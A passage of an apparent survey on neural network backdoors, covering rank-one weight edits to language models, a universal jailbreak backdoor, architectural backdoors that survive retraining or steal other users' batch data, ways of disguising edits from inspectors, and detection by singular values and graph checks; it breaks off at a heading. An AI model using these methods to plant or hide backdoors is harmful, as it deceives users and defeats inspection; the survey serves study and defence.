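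Li and colleagues discuss two defences, neither of which involves inspecting the weights: fine-tuning the model and searching the training data for poisoned examples. Fine-tuning mostly failed, and the search would find nothing because the attacker doesn't poison a public dataset. Li and colleagues also point out that an attacker can choose among many layers, since edits anywhere from layer 15 to layer 35 of GPT-2-XL worked almost every time.

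### Concepts as triggers, and later attacks

In *Concept-ROT*, Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2025) replaced the trigger word with a concept, such as computer science. Texts about one subject tend to push a layer's neuron outputs in the same direction, and that direction can serve as the key for a single rank-one edit.

Unlike "tq", a concept trigger has no fixed wording for a tester to guess. The victim can also set it off without the attacker, just by asking about the subject. Reese and colleagues list abstract concepts among the new kinds of trigger that make existing detection methods impractical for large language models.

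*Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025) describes an edit that makes a model comply with many kinds of forbidden requests whenever the trigger is present. The attacker averages the key over contexts that cover the topics most models refuse to discuss, to make it reliable. The trigger is again a rare string, such as "cf", because using real words risked leaking the trigger.

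### Inspection with the original model

An inspector who has the original weights can subtract them from the model's current weights. After a ROME edit, the difference ΔW is zero in every matrix but one, and in that matrix it has rank one, meaning that only one singular value is above zero. Making the edit a thousand times weaker makes that singular value a thousand times smaller but leaves the others at zero, so without rounding, the edit would stand out however small it was. In practice, storing weights in a common 16-bit format adds rounding errors to ΔW that limit how small an edit can be detected, but these errors are hundreds of times smaller than the weights themselves.

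BadEdit is nearly as conspicuous. The attack uses at most 30 keys (15 with the trigger and 15 without), so ΔW, the change to each edited matrix, has rank 30 at most. In GPT-2-XL, this means at least 1,570 of ΔW's 1,600 singular values are zero. Ordinary fine-tuning of a whole matrix changes it in far more directions.

The difference, ΔW, can also show which subjects were edited. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, studied edits that change many facts at once. The rank of ΔW equals the number of edited facts. Multiplying ΔW by C undoes the distortion that C⁻¹ introduced, so the rows of the result are combinations of the edited keys. To identify the subjects, Sun and colleagues compute a key for every name on a candidate list and check how much of it lies in the space those rows span.

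They tested this on GPT-J, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), with 10, 50 or 100 edited facts. The method found 93–100% of the edited subjects. It needs an estimate of C, for which 100 text samples were enough. When they could see only the two models' outputs, they found as few as 43% of the subjects in the batches of 100.

These edits changed facts rather than planting backdoors, but BadEdit relies on the same algebra, so an inspector could try every rare word as a candidate trigger and might well recover "tq". Finding a trigger could be harder than finding a person's name, because Sun and colleagues' method depends on a subject having nearly the same key in every sentence, and Li and colleagues found that a trigger's key varies a great deal.

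An editor can also disguise the subjects. Sun and colleagues designed an edit with the same effect on the real keys but with rows that point towards decoys. Across 100 edits to Llama 3, the average position of the true subjects in the ranking went from 51, which is almost perfect, to 394, and 96% of the edits still worked. The disguise does not raise the rank of ΔW, so an inspector can still see that someone has edited the matrix and roughly how many changes they made.

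Legitimate edits also produce low-rank differences. A developer who corrects 30 outdated facts leaves a difference of rank 30, and a LoRA adapter changes each matrix by a low-rank amount. A low-rank difference is therefore good evidence that someone edited the weights, but it is little help in determining why.

If someone fine-tunes the model after editing it, ΔW contains both the edit and the fine-tuning changes, and it no longer has low rank. The edit may still show up as an unusually large singular value, but the inspector has to distinguish it from the other changes. This is harder without the original model, because the inspector can't compute ΔW and has to look for the edit in the full weights.

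### Inspection without the original model

Random matrices provide a simple model of this problem. Suppose W is an n-by-n matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n. For large n, its singular values range from 0 to about 2. An attacker adds a rank-one matrix θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors independent of W. The strength of the edit, θ, is its only nonzero singular value.

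A standard result in random matrix theory is that when θ is greater than 1, the edited matrix has a singular value of about θ + 1/θ, separate from the rest. The noise adds the 1/θ, which makes the edit visible even when θ is between 1 and 2. When θ is 1 or less, the largest singular value stays at about 2, as it would without the edit.

| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Match with the edit's true direction |
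| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | about 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 5.20 | 0.98 |

The last column is a cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. When θ is above 1, it equals √(1 − 1/θ²). An inspector who finds an edit of strength 1.5 can therefore only roughly estimate the key that activates it.

The method is still much more sensitive than looking at individual weights. With n = 4,096, a typical weight is about 0.016. An edit of strength 1.5 changes it by about 0.0004, or 2%, which is too small to see in a histogram of the weights. The same edit raises the largest singular value from 2.00 to 2.17, far more than the typical variation between random matrices, which is less than 0.01.

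At a strength of 0.8, the singular values contain no usable trace of the edit. An inspector would need other information, such as knowing that most entries of u or v are zero. Even then, the direction can be too hard for any known efficient algorithm to find.

### Real matrices are not noise

Training also produces large singular values, because storing ordinary knowledge requires strong directions. An edit therefore has to stand out from these as well as from noise. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often edits do, by comparing single-fact ROME edits with the strongest singular direction of each edited matrix, without using the original weights.

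The cosine similarity between the strongest direction and the edit was 0.98 in GPT-2-XL, so the two were almost identical. It was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the second, third and fourth directions matched the edit better than the first. The same editing method therefore produces an obvious outlier in GPT-2-XL but not in Llama 3.

Youssef and colleagues also removed the strongest directions to see whether this would undo the edit. Removing one direction restored the original answer for 87% of edits in GPT-2-XL but only 5% in Llama 3. When they removed whichever number of directions worked best, up to 15, they restored the original answer for 94% of edits in GPT-2-XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. Llama 3 did as well on six language tests after the removal as before it.

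This method is useful for removing edits even when it fails to detect them, because a defender can remove the top 15 directions without knowing whether the weights were edited. But *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) warns that one singular direction may hold information about several facts, so removing it may delete legitimate knowledge along with the edit.

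Edits can also change how similar a matrix's rows are to each other, but this trace depends even more on the model. In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, a ROME edit shifts more than 80% of the rows in the same direction, making them more alike. For one type of fact in GPT-2-XL, the average similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold. In Llama 3, the edit shifts about half the rows in one direction and half in the opposite direction, and the average similarity hardly changes.

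How easily an edit can be found also depends on the editing method. AlphaEdit, a later relative of ROME, restricts each edit to directions that the model's existing knowledge barely uses. Its designers wanted to avoid damaging the model, but the restriction also made the edits harder to find. Youssef and colleagues trained a tool to read the new answer from an edited matrix. It was correct for at least 88% of ROME-style edits but less than 3% of AlphaEdit edits. To reverse AlphaEdit changes in Llama 3, they had to remove 2,162 of each edited matrix's 4,096 singular directions, and even then they recovered only 64% of the original answers.

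Spreading an edit over several layers has a similar effect. A change that needs a strength of 1.5 in one matrix needs roughly 0.5 in each of three layers if it is split equally. In the random-matrix model, an inspector would see the single edit but miss all three smaller ones. Li and colleagues spread BadEdit over three layers to make the edits more stable, which also made them harder to detect this way. But an inspector who had the original model to compare against would find three low-rank differences instead of one.

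Nobody appears to have run these reference-free tests on BadEdit or Concept-ROT. The results for edited facts suggest that a scan would work on GPT-2-XL but be much less reliable on newer models. Reese and colleagues found the same trend for weight analysis in general, which worked best on smaller models with reference sets and got worse on large ones.

### How small an edit can be

An attacker who wants to stay below the threshold needs to know how small an edit can be and still work. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derived the answer for a change to one layer. Let z be the layer's input and δ the change in the layer's output that would give the desired final answer. The smallest edit that achieves this is

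ΔW = δzᵀ / ‖z‖²,

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. This matrix has rank one, and its strength is ‖δ‖/‖z‖. An edit that changes the answers to s inputs has rank s at most. Low rank is therefore a property of the most economical edits in general, and not a quirk of ROME.

When C is the identity matrix, ROME's formula reduces to this one. Otherwise, ROME's edit is larger than necessary because it avoids directions that ordinary keys use. This protects clean accuracy but, other things being equal, makes the edit easier to detect.

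A random matrix of the kind described above leaves the length of a typical input roughly unchanged, so ‖z‖ is about the length of the layer's normal output. The smallest edit therefore has a strength above the visibility threshold of 1 only if it shifts the output by more than the output's normal length. A shift of half that length needs a strength of only 0.5 and could easily change a model's answer, so an efficient edit can be effective and still be invisible to someone who has only the edited matrix.

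Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer classifier. For one input, the smallest sufficient edit had a strength of 0.42 in the first layer and 0.10 in the fourth. They then trained each layer separately to change the answer while keeping the edit small. Every successful edit was larger than the predicted minimum. The closest had a strength of 0.110, compared with a minimum of 0.104. In a ten-layer network, the total size of the edit fell as they let more layers change.

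Any edit that changes a network's answer, whichever layers it alters, has a proven minimum total size of γ/(√2·L). Here γ is the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score, and L is the network's sensitivity, the most its scores can move per unit of change in the weights. For one image in a ResNet18 classifier, γ was 2.55 and L about 564, so no edit smaller than about 0.003 could change the answer. Setting the smallest 16% of the weights to zero, an edit of size 0.073, did not change the answer, but setting 17% to zero, an edit of size 0.091, did.

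That guarantee covers only one image. A backdoor has to respond to its trigger in many inputs without affecting the others, so it will usually need a larger edit than the minimum for a single input. The exact formula also requires working backwards from the final output to the edited layer, which is not strictly possible in a language model. Evans and Tanner use an approximation there, which they describe as a guide to which layers are sensitive rather than a guarantee. In Phi-2, a small language model, the later layers were more sensitive than the earlier ones.

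They also trained backdoors that start working only when someone compresses the model. One image classifier gave the attacker's answer on 10% of triggered images, which is chance level for ten classes. After they reduced the last layer's matrix from rank 10 to rank 8, it did so on 96%. This kind of compression discards the directions with the smallest singular values, and in this network those directions had suppressed the backdoor. An inspector who checked only for unusually large singular values would have missed them.

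## Backdoors in the network's architecture

Hong and colleagues, and later the people who edited language models, planted backdoors by changing the values of weights. A cautious user can remove such a backdoor by discarding all the weights and retraining the network from random values on trusted data. But retraining leaves the architecture unchanged, and most users copy the architecture from someone else's code. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a backdoor built into the architecture can survive retraining.

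The attacker can change only the network's definition, and only with common operations. They can't run code on the user's machine or control the weights once the user starts training.

### A branch with nothing to train

Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain the design using AlexNet, an image classifier. Its convolutional layers feed a pooling layer, which averages their output down to a fixed size. Fully connected layers then classify the image. They added a connection from the original image to the pooling layer and replaced that layer with one that also detects a trigger, a 3 × 3 checkerboard in the corner of the image.

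The detector works on pixel values p that run from −1 (black) to 1 (white). For each pixel it computes (eᵖ − 1)¹⁰, which is about 224 for white, 0 for mid-grey, and only 0.01 for a pixel three-quarters of the way from black to white. This picks out white pixels and ignores almost everything else. Using −p in place of p picks out black pixels in the same way. The branch averages each result over every 3 × 3 region and multiplies the two averages together. A checkerboard with five white and four black pixels then gives about 12,400, while an all-white region gives about 2. (The power of 10 is the setting they give for a simpler version that detects a white square.)

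The pooling layer adds this number to its normal output. On most photographs the number is close to zero and the classifier works as usual. On a triggered image, the fully connected layers receive values far outside the range they were trained on, and these values overwhelm any information from the picture.

The detector is crude because the averages ignore where the pixels are. Any small region that mixes pure black and pure white, such as the edge of a printed letter, would also activate it.

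### What the branch needs in order to survive

Retraining replaces every learned weight, so the attacker can rely only on parts that training doesn't touch. The trigger detector therefore has to work on the input image directly. After a few convolutional layers, the image has become numbers whose meaning depends on the weights, and retraining changes the order of the filters even when the data is the same. A detector placed there would have no fixed pattern to look for. The detector must also be built from operations that have no learned weights, such as exponentials, averages and products.

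The signal then needs a route to the output. The 2022 preprint required a path with no trainable parameters that could cancel the signal, although the signal in the attack it describes passes through trainable layers. Bober-Irizar and colleagues relaxed this condition in the version published in 2023, allowing trainable layers if the detector rarely fires by accident during training. Training corrects only errors on training examples, so if the branch adds nothing to those examples, training does not adjust the later weights to cancel it. In some designs the detector fired too often, and the network learned to subtract the signal.

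A standard classifier connects all its output neurons in the same way, so an attacker who doesn't know the future weights can't tell which class the large values will favour. To let the attacker choose the class, Bober-Irizar and colleagues also built a version of another classifier, VGG-11, in which the branch feeds a single output neuron. After retraining from scratch, the network gave the attacker's chosen class on 100% of triggered images, whichever class that was. However, an inspector could easily notice the unusual output layer.

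### Fifty training runs per model

For the main experiment, the researchers put backdoors into VGG-11 classifiers for CIFAR-10 in three ways: by poisoning, by hand-editing the weights with Hong and colleagues' method, and by adding the branch. After checking that all three worked, they reset the weights to random values and trained the networks on photographs of 12 celebrities. They trained each model 50 times because the outcome depends partly on the random starting weights.

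The poisoned and hand-edited backdoors disappeared, and the trigger affected those networks no more than it affected networks that had never had a backdoor. In the networks with the branch, the trigger cut accuracy to about 8%, the level of random guessing among 12 classes. The paper describes the drop as eightfold in one place and tenfold in another. Adding the checkerboard to four sample photographs of different people changed the answer for each to "Will Smith" with 100% confidence. The branch modestly reduced clean accuracy. It also survived retraining on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, again with 50 runs per model.

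If the user keeps the supplied weights, the branch gives the attacker little advantage over poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the best of 50 networks with the branch fell from 80.2% accuracy to 10.0% when the trigger was present, and the best of 50 poisoned networks fell from 81.2% to 10.1%.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. The architectural backdoor kept working, the backdoor planted by data poisoning faded slowly, and the hand-edited one vanished after a single pass over the data. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that their hand-edited backdoors largely survived fine-tuning. Bober-Irizar and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the hand-editing attack and switched to a different dataset, and either could explain the disagreement.

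### Logic gates without weights

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) replaces the crude checkerboard detector with exact logic gates. It computes the NAND of two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, as the sign of (1 − a) + (1 − b), which is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Any logical condition can be built from NAND gates, so an attacker can make any exact pattern the trigger. Unlike Hong and colleagues' gates, these have no weights or biases for retraining to overwrite.

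They also describe a way to make the backdoor impossible to unlearn. Let f(x) be the classifier's output, and let d(x) be a detector that gives 1 on the trigger and 0 on everything else. The backdoored network outputs

f(x) × (1 − d(x)).

On a triggered input, the output is zero for every class, whatever weights f has. Even if the user finds the trigger and trains the network on triggered images with the correct labels, training does not change the weights. As with Hong and colleagues' guard bias, this is because small changes to the weights leave the output at zero.

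Langford and colleagues sorted architectural backdoors into 12 types, according to how the branch detects the trigger, how the signal travels, and whether the attacker chooses the answer. The signal can travel along its own path, through the network's normal layers, or in and out of them at several points. The team built all 12 for CIFAR-10 classifiers, and each had a 100% attack success rate with no loss of clean accuracy. Ten of them needed between 6 and 22 extra lines of code. Eleven slowed the network down by 3.5–8%, and the other made it more than 100 times slower.

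Their most important result for weight inspection is that clean and backdoored networks trained from the same random seed, as a control, ended with weights that were identical bit for bit. A histogram, a list of singular values or a detector trained on thousands of models therefore could not tell the two networks apart. Backdoors with less exact trigger detectors do alter training and produce different weights, but a user would need a clean network trained from the same seed to notice.

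The attacker can also insert the backdoor after training. Langford and colleagues added exact detectors to a ResNet18 they had already trained, and its accuracy stayed at 92.96%.

### Reading and replacing other users' answers

A backdoor made of operations can do things that a changed weight can't. Servers usually run several users' requests through a model together, as a batch, to use the hardware more efficiently. Each answer should depend only on that user's own request, but Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built backdoors for language models that break this separation.

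The attacker sends a prompt that begins with the trigger. A branch in the model's first layer adds up some of the internal values for each request and compares the total with a stored constant. If the two match, the branch copies data from one position in the batch to another. One version sends the victim's answer to the attacker, and another gives the victim the attacker's answer. Both always work once the branch detects the trigger, because they only copy memory.

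Another version steers the victim's request by altering how one or two layers process it. One test aimed to make the model repeat the user's question in its reply, which would expose the question as well as the answer. With the best choice of layer, this worked on 88% of prompts for Gemma (2 billion parameters), 100% for Qwen2-VL (2 billion) and 99% for Apertus (8 billion). The unaltered models repeated the question at most 8% of the time. Attackers can't choose who shares their batch, so the attack is better suited to eavesdropping on strangers than to targeting a particular person.

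The stored constant comes from running the trigger through the finished model. Retraining from scratch would change the internal values that the trigger produces, so this backdoor would probably stop working, unlike one that reads the raw input.

Küchler and colleagues also wrote a checker that can prove a network safe from this kind of attack. It labels every value in the computation with the lowest and highest numbered users whose data could have influenced it. Adding two values from user 2 gives the label (2, 2), while adding a value from user 2 to one from user 5 gives (2, 5), and no later operation can narrow that range. If every output has only its own user's label, no user's data can have reached another user's output. The checker doesn't need a trusted copy of the network or a guess at the trigger, because it tests the same rule for every model.

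They ran it on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. The files were in ONNX, a common format that stores a network as a graph of operations. The checker proved 361 of them safe and found leaks between users in 269. The leaks were accidental and came from a standard operation that stores numbers at lower precision and sets its scale from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. The other 1,050 files got neither result, because the checker needs fixed array sizes and a rule for every operation in the graph. Each proof also covers only the input size that was checked, so a user who runs the model at several sizes has to repeat the check for each one.

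The method won't find an ordinary architectural backdoor, such as Bober-Irizar and colleagues' branch. That branch uses only the image that contains the trigger and changes only the output for that image, so a network containing it could pass the check.

### Whether people notice the extra code

Someone reading the code might notice a backdoor that is only a few lines long. Langford and colleagues tested this with 11 people from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD students. In one exercise, participants who didn't know about backdoors compared pairs of network definitions and picked the backdoored one about a third of the time. They mostly explained their choices by simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

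The researchers then told participants that the code might contain backdoors, explained what these do, and gave them two minutes per network. Participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 viewings (37%), and half of these identifications were tentative. They also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 viewings of clean networks, most often a standard function that downloads pretrained weights. One backdoor used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like the letter x. Only one of six people spotted it, even though the editing program displayed a warning about unusual characters.

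Langford and colleagues call these results anecdotal, which is fair given the numbers. Two minutes is also very little time for a security review. A later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), gives the 37% more weight than it deserves by attributing it to "professional reviewers".

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, where they put backdoors into models that process both images and text. When a trigger word appears, a branch adds a fixed vector to one layer's output, which pushes the model towards a chosen behaviour, such as promoting a brand. To compute the vector, they take the layer's average output over prompts that involve the behaviour and subtract its average over prompts that don't. Fourteen people reviewed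 the code. After a warning, one of them found the backdoor in one of the two models.

Langford and colleagues also tested chatbots as reviewers. In January 2024, Google's Bard explicitly identified about half of six backdoors, while GPT-3.5 found almost none. Current models read code far better, so these scores are a poor guide to what automated review could find now.

### Comparing the graph with a published design

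Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of TrojAI because they thought comparing a network's definition with the published design was straightforward. A program can do this comparison, so it matters little that people do it poorly when they are in a hurry.

If the architecture is well known, the user can load the supplied weights into a trusted copy of it. This removes the branches that Langford and colleagues built, without the user having to find them, because the branches have no weights and the surrounding network's weights are the same with or without them. It would also remove the branch in Briglia and colleagues' attack. That attack stores its steering vector among the model's weights, and the vector would be a clue to the backdoor because a clean copy of the architecture has no place for it.

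Comparing an architecture with a reference version is harder when legitimate versions differ. Langford and colleagues point out that PyTorch's own ResNet code departs from the original paper, and that a popular community version differs from both. A comparison would flag these harmless differences along with any malicious ones, and the user would have to judge each one. Attackers can also insert a branch while converting a finished network into an exported computational graph. This leaves no trace in the source code, so the comparison has to cover the exported file. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep the original specification so that they can make this comparison. But compilers merge and rearrange operations to make networks faster, so even a legitimate exported graph may not match its source line by line.

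New architectures are harder to check because they have no published design to compare with. Some developers find architectures by automated search, which can produce many irregular connections and unexplained constants. Asking the seller to justify each one won't help much if the only true explanation is that the design scored well in the search.

An inspector can still look for the features that a backdoor needs to survive retraining. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from input to output. Their 2022 preprint concluded that simple heuristics were enough for protection, but the published version dropped that claim. Langford and colleagues later showed that a branch can start from the network's class scores instead of the raw input. The attacker also knows in advance what those scores mean. Only one of the eight people who saw a backdoor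 of this kind identified it.

They advise finding the few places where the data has a meaning that doesn't depend on the weights, such as the input, the output and any frozen layers, and checking what happens to the data before it reaches trainable layers. This narrows the search considerably, even in a large network, but it applies only to backdoors that must survive retraining. When the user keeps the supplied weights, a branch can read values anywhere in the network, as Küchler and colleagues' branch does.

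Banning suspicious operations is less promising because the same logic gate can be built in many ways. Using four operations per gate, Langford and colleagues found 1,067 exact ways to build NAND and 7,709 that were nearly exact. They instead suggest banning long chains of operations without weights, with exceptions for known harmless ones. Drawing the network's graph and looking for a separate path can also help, but part of YOLOv5, a popular and harmless object detector, closely resembles a backdoor. One common drawing tool also shows only the parts that have weights.

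A user who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor can try to disable the trigger. Langford and colleagues added small trainable layers before and after the network. Training these layers changes the image that reaches the hidden detector, so the attacker's pattern no longer matches. In their tests, this disrupted the backdoors and reduced accuracy only slightly. The branch is still there, and some other input may activate it, but the attacker no longer knows which.

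### What the repository scans counted

How often architectural backdoors occur outside research is unclear. Childress and colleagues write that the Guardian scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged 352,000 issues in 51,700 models, which they present as evidence of backdoor-like branches. The figures come from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), where 352,000 is the total number of "unsafe/suspicious issues", not a count of architectural backdoors. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes the scanning mainly as protection against a different danger, model files that can run malicious code when opened.

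The scanner has a category for architectural backdoors, and Childress and colleagues name one public model file, SoccerTwos, that it labelled suspicious. They add that no public analysis has shown the flagged branches can be triggered, although elsewhere in the survey they describe similar findings as confirmed.

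## A hand-built network that checks an MD5 hash

A backdoor needs only a few logic gates, but with many thousands someone can write an entire program into a network's weights. The trading firm Jane Street did this for a puzzle it published in February 2025. Readers got the file with every weight and had to work out what the network computed.

The puzzle network has no useful task that could conceal a backdoor, so it is not an attack. It does resemble a backdoored network in that it outputs 0 for almost any text that anyone types in, so testing it reveals very little. Jane Street later described how a university student called Alex solved the puzzle, including his dead ends, which makes his the best documented attempt to recover hand-set logic from weights.

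### The last two layers

The puzzle came with one example input, "vegetable dog", and advice to start with the last two layers. Alex plotted the weights and saw that they were all whole numbers. Training changes weights in tiny steps and almost never leaves them all as whole numbers, so somebody had designed this network by hand.

The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons in three groups of 16. The groups have identical weights, but their biases go up by one from each group to the next. The last layer is a single neuron that multiplies the three groups by 1, −2 and 1, adds everything up, and has a bias of −15. Alex realised that these two layers compare 16 numbers computed by the rest of the network with 16 stored numbers. For a computed number v and a stored number x, the comparison is

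ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

Suppose x is 100:

| v | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 − 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 − 2 + 2 | 0 |
| 105 | 4 − 10 + 6 | 0 |

When v is below x, all three terms are zero. When v is above x by a whole number d, they sum to (d − 1) − 2d + (d + 1) = 0. The result is 1 if the numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. The last neuron is an AND gate with 16 inputs. It adds them to a bias of −15, so the total is 1 with sixteen matches and 0 with fifteen.

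Alex could read the 16 stored numbers straight from the biases. Each was a byte, a number from 0 to 255. He now knew what the earlier layers had to produce, but not which input would make them produce it.

### A ReLU as a set of constraints

Alex spent hours tracing connections by hand and found no circuit he could understand. He then decided to treat the network as a system of constraints and use a solver to find the input.

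Solvers are very good at linear programs, which consist only of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU is not linear, but it becomes a set of linear constraints with the help of one extra variable a that can only be 0 or 1. Let z be the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, let y be its output, and suppose z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a, and y ≤ z − L·(1 − a).

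If a is 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this forces y to equal z, so the neuron is on. If a is 0, the third constraint forces y to be 0, and z can't be positive, so the neuron is off.

In the two-input AND gate, for example, z is x₁ + x₂ − 1, L is −1 and U is 1. If y must be 1, a solver can work backwards to the inputs: a has to be 1, which makes z equal to 1, so both inputs must be 1.

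Once every a has a value, the remaining problem is an ordinary linear program. Choosing the values is hard because a thousand neurons that could each be on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹. Solvers can often rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but they aren't guaranteed to. Alex's solver ran for a long time without finishing.

### From 2 million neurons to 75,000

He then tried to make the problem smaller. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the neurons only copied a number from the layer before. Each layer can read only the previous one, so a number needed ten layers later has to be copied through all the layers in between.

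A copying neuron has one incoming connection with a weight of exactly 1. Alex merged each copying neuron with the neuron it copied, which doesn't change the network's output because a ReLU's output is never negative and a second ReLU leaves it unchanged. If all of a neuron's incoming weights were positive, its ReLU had no effect, so he removed the neuron and fed its inputs directly into the next layer. If two neurons in a layer had the same inputs, he kept one of them. Each merge could make others possible, so he repeated the process many times. This cut the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

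He next tried bound propagation, which works out the smallest and largest possible output of each neuron, one layer at a time. A neuron with weights of +1 and −1, no bias, and inputs between 0 and 1 has a total between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. Many neurons turned out to have only a few possible values.

That made a different kind of solver practical. A SAT solver works only with true-or-false variables, and Alex gave it one for each value that each neuron could take, such as "this neuron equals 1". The whole network needed 200,000 variables. After a day the solver had eliminated all but 20,000, then made no more progress.

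### Recognising MD5

Alex had good reason to think the remaining core was deliberately hard to solve. He thought a SAT solver would probably have solved a network with random weights, and that the designers must have wanted a puzzle that search alone could not solve. This suggested a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Unlike Alex, a defender with a suspicious file can't assume it contains anything interesting.

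The best-known functions of this kind are hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The network's layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks. Alex asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation and learned that nearly all of them do. This was only a rough clue, since MD5, an old and widely used hash function, is usually described as having 64 steps.

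Alex typed in some strings, computed several common hashes of each with separate programs, and compared the results with the numbers arriving at the equality test. Only MD5 matched. Inspecting the weights had shown him where in the network to look, but he had to run the network to identify the function.

There are 16 stored numbers because an MD5 hash is 16 bytes long. The solvers failed because succeeding would have meant reversing MD5. Researchers can easily construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given hash. Changing one letter of the input scrambles all 16 bytes, so an input that matches three bytes is no closer to the answer than one that matches none.

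### A bug that looked like a way in

Alex noticed that the network gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. He hoped this was a deliberate weakness and spent two days tracing it. He had Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program, recorded the values of its variables at each step, and searched the network for neurons with the same sequences of values. He used the resulting map from neurons to variables to find where the two calculations diverged.

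The bug was in the first seven layers, which compute the length of the input. MD5 stores the length in bits as a series of bytes. For 48 characters, or 384 bits, the bytes should be 128, 1, 0, 0, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384. The network stored 384, 0, 0, 0 instead, although a byte can't exceed 255. Alex worked out how the error spread through the later blocks and wrote a modified MD5 that reproduced it, but this version looked just as hard to reverse. When he wrote to Jane Street about the bug, he learned that it was an accident.

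The bug shows how matching a network to a known program can mislead. The network agreed with MD5 on every short string, so someone who tested only short strings would have concluded that it computed MD5. If the difference had been deliberate, it would have been a hidden behaviour triggered by strings longer than 32 characters.

### Two English words

Alex's only remaining option was to guess the answer. The designers had made it easy to find by choosing two lowercase English words with a space between them, and had left hints about this format in the puzzle. Alex had already tried all pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words, which is 100 million guesses. He found the answer with a longer list.

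The answer was "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. If the designers had used 20 random lowercase letters instead, there would have been about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and a computer trying a billion a second would have needed about 600 billion years to try them all. Alex would still have understood the mechanism and known the target hash, but would not have found the input. Some backdoors deliberately use one-way checks like this.

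An independent write-up, *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), confirms most of the structure. It counts 2,721 linear layers and 55 inputs, one per character, in a 1.1-gigabyte file. It also checks the equality test for every stored value from 1 to 254 against every possible byte, and only the matching byte gives 1. It reads the weights without loading the file in the usual way, which is a sensible precaution with an untrusted file.

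The write-up gives a total running time of about 1.2 seconds and concludes that the 2,719 layers before the equality test were never needed. That is true only for someone who already knows that those layers compute MD5. The write-up dates from May 2026, after the solution was public, and its list of guesses, which starts with the right answer, came from Sutton's essay. It also prints the hash in two versions that differ by one digit, and the byte values it lists match the first.

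The write-up also states that no other input passes the test, which is almost certainly wrong. There are 2¹²⁸ possible MD5 hashes, or about 3 × 10³⁸, but about 2 × 10⁶¹ strings of 31 printable characters, so on average some 10²² strings share each hash. The network very probably has an enormous number of working triggers, and "bitter lesson" is the only one anyone can find.

### Why solvers have no general shortcut

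The puzzle's designers chose a hard function, but ReLU networks can be hard to solve even without cryptography. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a compact proof that starts from the satisfiability problem (SAT). The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false values for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause looks like "a or not b or c". No known method is fast for every list.

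Wurm turns any such list into a network. Pairs of neurons output 1 for each true item in a clause and 0 for each false one. If s is the number of true items, another pair computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which is 0 when s is 0 and 1 when s is 1, 2 or 3. A last neuron adds up the results for all m clauses and subtracts m − 1, so its output is positive only if every clause holds. The last neuron in Jane Street's network has the same design, with m = 16.

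A satisfiability problem with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network of only about 1,200 neurons. A fast general method for finding inputs that activate a chosen neuron would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, so finding such inputs is NP-hard.

In the worst case, finding a backdoor is even harder than solving the puzzle. Solving the puzzle requires finding one input that makes the network output 1, while finding a backdoor requires determining whether some patch produces the target class on every image that carries it. Wurm proves that this problem belongs to a higher complexity class than checking whether a network is robust to small changes in its input. Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false, even an inspector with an instant, perfect robustness checker could need to run it an impractical number of times.

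The proof assumes that trigger pixels come from a fixed set of values, as they do in a real image file. Trigger inversion usually lets them take any value, which can produce false alarms. Wurm gives the clause "u or not u", which is always true, as an example. In the network for this clause, the neurons for "u" respond only when the input is above ½, and those for "not u" only when it is below. At exactly ½ neither responds, so the network behaves as if the clause were false. This value alone makes a clean network look backdoored. Wurm suggests that something similar may explain why trigger inversion so often returns triggers that nobody planted.

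### Proving that a backdoor is absent

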